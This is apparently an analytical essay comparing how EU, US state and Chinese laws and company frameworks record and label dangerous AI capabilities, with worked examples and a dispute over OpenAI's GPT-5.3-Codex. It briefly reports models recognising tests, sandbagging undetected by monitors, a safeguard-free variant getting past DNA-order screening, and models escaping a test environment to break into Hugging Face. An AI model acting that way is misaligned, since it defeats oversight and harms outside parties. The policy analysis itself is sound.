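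California may have chosen the better recipient. Incident reports there go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives large developers' summaries of risk from internal use. An emergency office already has reason to talk to hospitals, because fires and earthquakes send people there. New York requires reports sooner but sends them to a department that knows banks and insurers. A company that operates in both states has to meet New York's shorter deadline anyway, so the practical question is whether DIGIT will share the reports with people who know how to issue a warning.

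Illinois' SB 315 resembles the other two laws and adds independent audits of whether companies comply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' legislation as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law adds a register of companies.

### China: filing by service

China's system is older and is based on user-facing services. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could shape public opinion has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended the requirements for security assessment and filing to generative AI services with similar influence on the public. The regulator publishes lists of the filed services and the companies behind them.

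A Chinese reader can therefore check whether a particular chatbot has been through the procedure, which a New Yorker cannot do with DIGIT's list of companies. But filing depends on a service's influence over the public, so the filings are a poor guide to other dangers. The provider of a chatbot that recommends recipes to millions of people may have to file, while a firm that built Corvid only for its own engineers would have no public service to register.

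### Federal law

Beyond these state laws, there was no general federal duty to file in late 2026. 張 (2026) reported in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems by 4 November. The federal arrangement of June 2026 is voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill.

The federal government has tried to override state rules without such a law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), aims to override state AI laws. Alston & Bird say the order is titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" and is meant to challenge state laws regarded as burdensome. An executive order can direct federal agencies to go to court, but it cannot repeal a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE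 Act eight days after the order, and DIGIT opened its portal the following November.

Under section 1422 of New York's law, DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. It must still send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities, and it breaks New York's law if it falls short of the federal standard. The substitution covers only incident reports, so the state's requirements for registration, model reports and summaries of internal use would still apply.

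If an act of Congress displaced the state laws outright, the hospital's loss would depend on which duties the act removed. The team would hardly notice if DIGIT's list of companies disappeared, but it would miss the model reports unless companies kept publishing them by choice.

### What the public can look up

The table compares the main duties. "Public sees" refers to information the law provides for making public, whether or not the authority has published it yet.

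| Duty | Subject of the record | Main contents | Recipient | Public sees | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Model | Evidence that the model meets the condition, such as a compute estimate | European Commission | Names on a list of models with systemic risk | Two weeks |
| EU high-risk database | System | Provider, system and intended purpose | EU database | Most entries | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
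| New York registration | Developer | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | DIGIT | List of developers | 1 January 2027, then every two years |
| New York model report | Model | Uses and restrictions; for large developers, summaries of catastrophic risk | Anyone, on the developer's website | The report, minus redactions | At or before release |
| New York internal-use summary | Risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | DIGIT | Nothing | 30 days after the quarter ends |
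| New York incident report | Event | Date, reasons, short description, link to internal use | DIGIT; police or a safety agency if urgent | Anonymised totals from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 if urgent |
| California model report | Model | Same as New York | Anyone, on the developer's website | The report, minus redactions | At or before release |
| California incident report | Event | Account of the incident | Office of Emergency Services | No individual reports | 15 days; 24 hours if urgent |
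| Illinois SB 315 | Model and event | Similar to California, plus independent audits | The public and the state | Framework and model report | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| China's filings | Algorithm or service | Details of the service and a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration | Lists of services and companies | Ten working days for algorithms |

No public register in the table has to include dangerous capabilities. The Chinese registers list services, the New York register lists companies, and the EU's high-risk database will describe each system's intended purpose. The EU's list of models comes closest, because inclusion implies that a model is among the most capable. But the entry for a model that can design a pathogen could look the same as the entry for one that can break into a hospital's computers.

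Officials hold better information than the public does. DIGIT will have summaries of internal risk, and the Commission can demand a developer's documentation. These laws are a real advance for a regulator that wants to know whom to question, but most other third parties get only a name or a total.

Better forms could close part of the gap with little extra work. The Commission could list the relevant kinds of risk beside each model on its list, and DIGIT could ask developers for the same brief description. Neither would have to reveal how a model carries out an attack, so secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a label than a full test report. A label can still do harm if it is wrong, or if it points criminals towards the model most worth stealing. Developers would also dispute entries to protect their reputations.

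For now, a hospital that wants to know whether a new model can break into its login server has to read the model report on the developer's website and rely on the developer's own description of what the model can do.

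## How dangerous capability is described

The hospital may read in a model report that Corvid's ability to attack computer systems is "severe". The developer arrived at that word through a series of decisions, most of which it could have made differently.

### From a test to a level

A developer labels a model's capability in four steps, and some information is lost at each one. The developer chooses a harm to test for, tries to draw out the model's best performance, compares the result with a capability threshold, and states a level.

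Describing capability by type of harm leaves some dangers out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks cover help with biological weapons, cyber attack and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover mass persuasion or a model that copies itself across servers. Testing can also leave gaps within a category. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risk but not chemical risk. Someone who saw "chemical and biological" on a label would naturally assume that the developer had tested for both.

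Drawing out the best performance is called *elicitation*. Testers write the prompts, supply tools, and decide how many attempts the model gets. Suppose Corvid breaks into a test server in 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^n,

which is 40 percent for ten attempts and over 99 percent for a hundred. The developer could truthfully report 5, 40 or 99 percent. An attacker needs only one success, so the last figure matters most to the hospital, but it means little unless the developer also gives n.

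Deciding whether a model meets a threshold takes judgement, because most thresholds are written descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Applying the first condition requires deciding what counts as "many", which no test score settles.

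OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company reached that rating for its model GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results are strong evidence about browsers and operating systems, but OpenAI still had to judge that they extended to many critical systems, and the hospital's scanners may differ from anything tested.

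Stating only a level leaves out the most information. A reader who sees "Critical" can't tell which of the two conditions the model met, or by how much. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the higher of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A yes-or-no label would not distinguish Mythos 5 from a model that fell far short of CB-2. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That is probably a better way to make decisions, but an overall assessment is harder to fit on a label.

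Developers also designed these thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but outsiders may need a warning earlier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that a hypothetical government-run project should require staff to report capabilities well before they reach an unacceptable level. A public label could similarly mark a model as "approaching severe", which would give the hospital time to replace its server.

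### The scales in use

The table compares levels for weapons that could cause mass casualties, where the companies' definitions are most alike. METR collected the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft definitions as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic's come from *CB Threat Models* and from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

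| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High (biological and chemical) | Give a novice with basic technical training the help needed to create a known threat |
| OpenAI | Critical (biological and chemical) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a regulated or new biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
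| Anthropic | CB-2 | Substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft | High (CBRN) | Give meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one |
| Microsoft | Critical (CBRN) | Give meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or make a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

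Companies use the same word for different abilities. A model that made it much easier for a low-skilled person to create a known weapon would be Critical at Microsoft, but that ability alone would make it only High at OpenAI. Companies also use different words for similar abilities. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern beginners and known weapons, but CB-1 applies only to weapons with catastrophic potential and covers their use as well as their creation, so a model could reach High without reaching CB-1.

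The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. As search engines and laboratory software improve, a model could add very little to what people already have and still count as a large improvement on the tools of 2021.

An outsider can learn little by comparing the ratings of Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and the short model summaries on its Transparency Hub list the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too. Astra's rating covers break-ins and Opus 5's covers weapons, so a hospital can't conclude that "Critical" is worse than "CB-1". It also can't use the CB-1 rating to judge how well Opus 5 could attack its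 login server.

Comparing two companies' models on one scale requires a common tester. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In a passage about coding, Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are both newer than GPT-5.2. The two claims differ somewhat in scope, and neither concerns danger, but CAISI's has the advantage of being based on the same tests, run by one tester on models from several companies.

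### With or without safeguards, and when

A model's *safeguards* include its training to refuse harmful requests and the separate programs, called classifiers, that block them. Testers can leave the safeguards on or turn them off, which may change the results enormously.

*FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, keeps two numbers apart for this reason: how often a model refuses harmful requests, and how severe its answers are when it complies. Suppose one model refuses 99 percent of requests but gives answers that score 0.9 out of 1 for severity. Another refuses only 10 percent, and its answers score 0.01. The average harm per request is the same for both:

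0.01 × 0.9 = 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009.

The first model is far more dangerous to the hospital, because an attacker who gets past its refusals gets expert help, while the second would mostly waste the attacker's time.

Anthropic released one underlying model as both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with different safeguards. It believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber requests. A label that described only one version would therefore mislead people about the other. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the testing group SecureBio, handles the same problem by covering two variants, one close to the launch version and one described as "railfree". The railfree variant found a way to get past some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would be inconvenient in practice.

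OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect what approved users of its Daybreak Blue programme can do, not what users of the default version can do. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help. The rating therefore overstates what an ordinary customer can do with Astra and is closer to what a thief could do with its weights. A useful label would give both the cyber results and the refusal rate.

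A description of dangerous capability also needs a date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Twenty-five days later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. "Cannot rule out", "treated as having" and "meets" express different degrees of certainty, and copying only the level into a spreadsheet loses that distinction.

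The definition behind a level can change as well. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, reports that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy instead asks whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. Readers comparing ratings from before and after the change would need to know which wording applied. Published results can change too. In the month after launch, OpenAI corrected the scores for a health test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and added notes about updated alignment tests.

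### Why a model may be more capable than its score

A test gives a *lower bound* on a model's capability, meaning that the model can do at least what it did in the test. If a model fails to break into a well-defended server, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, supplied too few tools or stopped too early.

The UK's AI Security Institute limits the number of tokens a model may use in some of its cyber tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's researchers found that without the limit, models would succeed too often for the researchers to estimate reliably how long a task the models can manage. They warned against reading any single result as a precise measure. A test also can't show which of two models is better once both score 100 percent. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing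 existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to last for years now reach this point in months.

Refusals also lower scores. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in some biology tests, but did better than a newer model on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of the questions and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If the refused questions are no harder than the others, the same model may score about 80 percent for someone who gets past the refusals.

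Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers with little time and restricted access are more likely to miss a model's dangerous abilities.

A harder problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. It might then hold back and score below its ability, even though everyone involved acted honestly. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell a test from real use even when it doesn't mention this. Searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests would therefore miss some cases. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

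The two findings make inspecting a model's reasoning, the usual check on a suspiciously low score, less reliable, so a developer could test Corvid carefully, report "moderate" in good faith and be wrong. But neither finding shows that a model has hidden a dangerous ability of its own accord. OpenAI told Astra to underperform, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that models' ability to recognise tests has not yet distorted the results much. Recognising a test also matters less in a hacking contest, which looks like a test to any competent hacker, than in a test of whether a model behaves well when it believes the situation is real.

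Some scores overstate what a model can do. The model may have memorised the answers, which is why OpenAI built its second test for Astra, or it may have attacked a practice server with no security team watching. A feat that the model really performed under the stated conditions is a lower bound on its ability, but not every percentage in a model report is.

### A standard for reporting tests

Readers could judge such problems better if developers described their tests in full. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for describing tests that use chemical and biological question sets. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test concerns, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, the results, comparison with human performance and the interpretation. A developer must identify the model version it tested and the safeguards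 that were active. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three model reports from spring 2025 against the standard. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 scored no higher than 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro no higher than 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. No report gave a sample question from its tests, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

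What a report omits can change what readers conclude about a model. In the o3 report, o3 seemed no better than the older o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, because both scored 59 percent on a test that required only one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although in one comparison the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

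All three scorers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might mark some criteria differently. They sent their marks to the companies and considered objections before finalising the scores. The reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was improving. STREAM assesses only the description of a test, so a developer can earn full marks by perfectly describing a useless one. A high STREAM score on a label would therefore not mean that the model was safe or well tested.

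### What chemical labels have that AI labels lack

Chemical companies once had a similar problem, because countries classified the same substance differently. The United Nations published the first edition of its Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) in 2003. It sorts dangers into common classes, such as flammable liquids and substances poisonous when swallowed, and divides most classes into categories with fixed criteria.

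The usual measure of a swallowed poison's toxicity is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. If that dose is between 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the substance belongs in category 2, and its label carries a skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and the phrase "Fatal if swallowed". A nurse can recognise the danger from the label without knowing which company filled the bottle or reading the test report. The system has only nine symbols, and some cover several related dangers.

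Most AI developers test for biological and cyber risks, so AI has the beginnings of common classes. But developers share no criteria for the levels within those classes, and no symbols or phrases. Chemical manufacturers usually classify their own products too, but a rival or an inspector can compare their data with the same published numbers, which is not possible with an AI criterion such as "many hardened real-world critical systems".

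GHS chemical labels describe how dangerous a substance is, regardless of how securely the buyer stores it. The equivalent for AI is a rating of how dangerous a model is without safeguards.

The comparison has limits. Countries may leave out parts of the GHS. The European Union, for example, does not use the mildest category for swallowed poisons. More importantly, a pure chemical keeps its properties, while a few weeks of extra training can change a model. Unlike a chemical, a model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. Developers could agree on common classes and standard phrases for AI fairly soon, but fixed criteria would need regular revision as models become too capable for the existing tests.

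### A label for Corvid

This specimen expands Corvid's short label into something the hospital could use. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Corvid 1.0, release version of 5 September 2026 |
| Harm | Offensive cyber |
| Level | Severe: finds and exploits unknown flaws without expert help |
| Scale | Developer's own safety framework, version 2.1; third of four levels |
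| Certainty | Demonstrated in tests |
| Without safeguards | Broke into 7 of 20 fully updated servers, with up to 50 attempts on each |
| With safeguards | Refused 460 of 500 requests for help with attacks |
| Testing | 12 to 23 September 2026, by the developer's staff |
| Test recognition | Written reasoning mentioned a test in 3 of the 20 cases |
| Not tested | Medical devices, industrial controls, deception of employees |

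Corvid broke into servers that had every update installed, so the hospital's team can infer that updates alone are not enough to keep Corvid out. The team should assume that Corvid could also get into the hospital's old login server.

The team can't infer that a fully updated server has a 35 percent chance of being breached. With only 20 servers tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 59 percent, even if they were a fair sample of servers in general. It could be higher still if Corvid held back in the three cases where it mentioned a test, or if an attacker made more than 50 attempts. The team can't use the label to judge the risk to the scanners, because nobody tested Corvid on medical devices. It also can't use the label to tell whether another company's "severe" model is better or worse at hacking.

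The 460 refusals are somewhat reassuring while Corvid runs only on its developer's machines, although it still answered 40 requests. The team should disregard that row if someone steals the weights.

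## Who decides when a classification is disputed

A dispute over a rating such as Corvid's "severe" could be about a fact, such as whether Corvid broke into seven of the 20 servers or whether its training took more than 10^25 operations. It could also be about whether a condition for the rating is a good sign of danger. For example, the developer of a mediocre chatbot may admit that its model passed the compute threshold but argue that inefficient training is the only reason. Or both sides may accept the rating but disagree about what the developer must do, such as how closely it must watch the model inside the company.

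Different classification disputes require different expertise. An engineer with the training records can settle a dispute about compute. Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes an expert in the relevant harm, such as a virologist or a security researcher. A developer's duties depend on the wording of a law or a safety framework, so lawyers are needed to interpret them. In practice, one body often decides all three, and under the companies' own frameworks that body is the developer.

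### The European procedure

A developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold can contest its classification as a GPAI model with systemic risk. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, the developer may submit arguments with its notification. These must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, even though the developer accepts that it exceeds the threshold.

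Corvid's developer submits its arguments with a notification that is due before training ends, so it has no finished model to test and would have to argue from smaller models or a partly trained Corvid. It might say that Corvid is a programming assistant that trails the leading models at everything except code. The hospital would want the Commission to reply that Corvid's skill with code is what makes it dangerous.

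The Commission must reject the developer's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer has failed to show that the model presents no systemic risks. The model is then classified as a model with systemic risk, so a doubtful case is decided against the developer. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

With designation, by contrast, the Commission has to make the case, even when it acts on an alert from the scientific panel. An alert does not oblige it to designate a model. Suppose a rival distils Corvid into a small model far below the compute threshold, and the panel learns that this model is very good at breaking into servers. The panel can alert the Commission, but the Commission still has to justify a designation by the criteria in Annex XIII, most of which concern size and reach.

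A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for reassessment after six months. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission designates the small model on 1 March 2027, the developer can first ask on 1 September. If the Commission confirms its decision on 1 December, the developer has to wait until June 2028 to ask again.

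Only developers of designated models can use this route. Article 52 offers no equivalent to developers whose models exceeded the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected, although they could presumably go to the EU's courts. The difference is odd, because developers who had to argue their case before their models were finished are the most likely to have new evidence later.

Outsiders have no formal part in the procedure. The hospital cannot ask the Commission to reconsider an exception and might never hear of one, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only the list of models in the class. The developer's arguments and the Commission's reply can stay confidential. If the developer succeeds, its model is left off the list, so outsiders cannot easily count how many developers have sought an exception.

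### When the provider exempts itself

For high-risk AI systems, the EU class based on use, the provider makes the first decision alone. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets it treat a system as outside the class, even though the system has a listed use, if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
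- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- it prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make

A system that profiles people is never exempt. This rules out a program that ranks job applicants by predicted performance, though a program that converts their applications to the Hospital Standard Form could be exempt.

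Under Article 6(4), as the EU adopted it in 2024, a provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show that reasoning to a national authority on request, and register the system in the EU database. The authority can later overrule the provider. Registration matters most to outsiders because they can see that a provider has exempted itself. A hospital choosing recruitment software could look up the entry and ask the supplier to defend the exemption.

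The Commission proposed to drop this registration duty in its draft AI Omnibus of 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). It argued that this would simplify the rules, because a provider that had concluded its system was not high-risk would no longer have to register it in a database of high-risk systems. But an authority can ask for the provider's reasoning only if it knows that the system exists, and without registration it would usually have to learn that from a complaint.

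The draft is not law, and the final amendments are in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks new and amended passages. Anyone relying on the exemption should check Articles 6(4) and 49(2) of that text to see whether the duty remains. Either way, the dispute has little to do with Corvid, because its danger does not depend on a listed use.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The American state laws leave more to the developer, because they require it to follow a safety framework it wrote itself. Unclear wording in such a framework can lead to a dispute, as it did over one of OpenAI's models.

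OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two levels in its framework. It was the company's first launch at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the rating was a precaution, because the company could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had High ability. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, completing 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks in one of them, but OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

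The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accepted the model's High cyber rating but argued that OpenAI had ignored the safeguards it required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group claimed the rating required protections against misalignment, in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before release. Since California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the group concluded that OpenAI had broken the law.

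OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require these safeguards for High cyber ability only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

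### Testing the two readings

The wording at issue is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists each capability level's risks alongside its safeguards. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The same column limits the safeguards against misuse to external deployment, so the drafters could have added an autonomy condition if they had wanted one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 rewrite, also says that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

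OpenAI's reading depends on the risks column, which describes how a model might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring and begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards starts by identifying the plausible ways a risk could arise. On this reading, if a model cannot act alone for long, there is no such risk to guard against.

A separate table in the framework, on capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, does not settle the question. For long-range autonomy, it lists a possible response of requiring a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High in any tracked category. In context, this probably means a model with both long-range autonomy and a High rating, which favours OpenAI. Taken literally, it would require a report for every High model.

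A passage that has had less attention seems to me the most damaging to OpenAI's position. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among its examples of how to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. This suggests that the argument about autonomy is one way to satisfy the safeguards requirement rather than a good reason to skip it, and that a developer should make it in a safeguards report, with evidence that the company's Safety Advisory Group can assess.

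The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. It wrote in its account of the network attacks that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the framework defines long-range autonomy as enough to carry out a whole severe attack without direction, including deceiving people where necessary. The model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in Irregular's test, so it is not clear that it had reached that level.

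OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason to assume that the model did not have it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber ability, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading. It monitored the model's use inside the company, but acknowledged that this monitoring ran after the fact and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

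I think the wording alone favours the Midas Project's case for the safeguards, though OpenAI's account of their purpose is plausible. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but whether a California court would do the same with a safety framework is an open question. Unless a court or the state's Attorney General intervenes, OpenAI interprets its own rule. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

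### What happened next

No public ruling has settled the dispute. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Nolan (2026) covered the complaint again in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* but reported no penalty or finding.

By then OpenAI had changed which document counts under California law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, states that it is the framework SB 53 requires. In announcing the change, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. This may be why Nolan in February described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding and in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

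The new document keeps almost the same definitions of cyber ability but renames High as Tier 2 and Critical as Tier 3. It also covers smaller-scale harm, using the threshold in California's law of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the new document's section on safety mitigations promises "appropriate" measures without tying a particular safeguard to each tier, and it covers internal use only "in some cases". A watchdog repeating the February complaint would therefore have fewer specific commitments to cite.

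The argument about autonomy resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack weakens OpenAI's defence for its later models, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. Better controls on internal use should protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

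A second dispute followed over whether the models met the condition for Critical. This question mattered much more, because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to qualify. But Johnston conceded that the definition was open to dispute, since it requires working attacks "of all severity levels" and the Hugging Face attack may not have included the most severe, such as taking control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

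On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, treating uncertainty about that level as it had treated uncertainty about High in February. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In February it had promised to state more explicitly in future versions what it meant about autonomy, so the rewrite is the natural place to do so.

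### Mythos 5 and a threshold it did not cross

In June 2026 Anthropic stated that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, but judged that it fell short of CB-2, the higher weapons threshold. That judgement raises the question of whether the threshold is in the right place.

The two statements are consistent because CB-2 is about replacing specialists, and a model can help specialists a great deal without replacing them. For example, if a model helped a state laboratory's 12 scientists finish a two-year project in one year, the laboratory would still need them. If CB-2 covered every significant form of help, it would no longer separate models that speed up experts from models that replace them, and a developer might want stronger safeguards for models that replace experts.

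One argument against the judgement is that a weapon is no less harmful to its victims when human experts did part of the work. Well-resourced groups are also the most able to finish a weapon, so helping them may add more danger than giving expert knowledge to someone with no laboratory. Mythos 5 might plausibly have met the earlier wording of CB-2, which did not require a model to replace anyone. Under the rule OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a judgement as unclear as this one might have gone the other way.

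Anthropic's reading of its own threshold is defensible, but the statement about well-resourced groups is more useful to an outsider than the verdict on CB-2. A health ministry that read only that the model had not crossed CB-2 could conclude it had nothing new to prepare for. If it also read the statement, it would have reason to check its stocks of vaccines and antidotes.

### The cost of each error

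Any line between dangerous and harmless models will put some models on the wrong side. Suppose that regulators examine 20 models, of which four are dangerous. Their test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average it flags

4 × 0.8 = 3.2 dangerous models and 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 harmless ones,

and it misses 0.8 dangerous models. Two-thirds of the flagged models are dangerous.

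The regulators could flag models on weaker evidence. Suppose the test then flags 95 percent of the dangerous models but also 30 percent of the harmless ones.

| Average result for 20 models | Original line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Harmless models flagged | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 67% | 44% |

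Lowering the threshold adds 3.2 false alarms and prevents 0.6 misses, so it is worth doing if one miss is worse than about 5.3 false alarms (3.2 ÷ 0.6).

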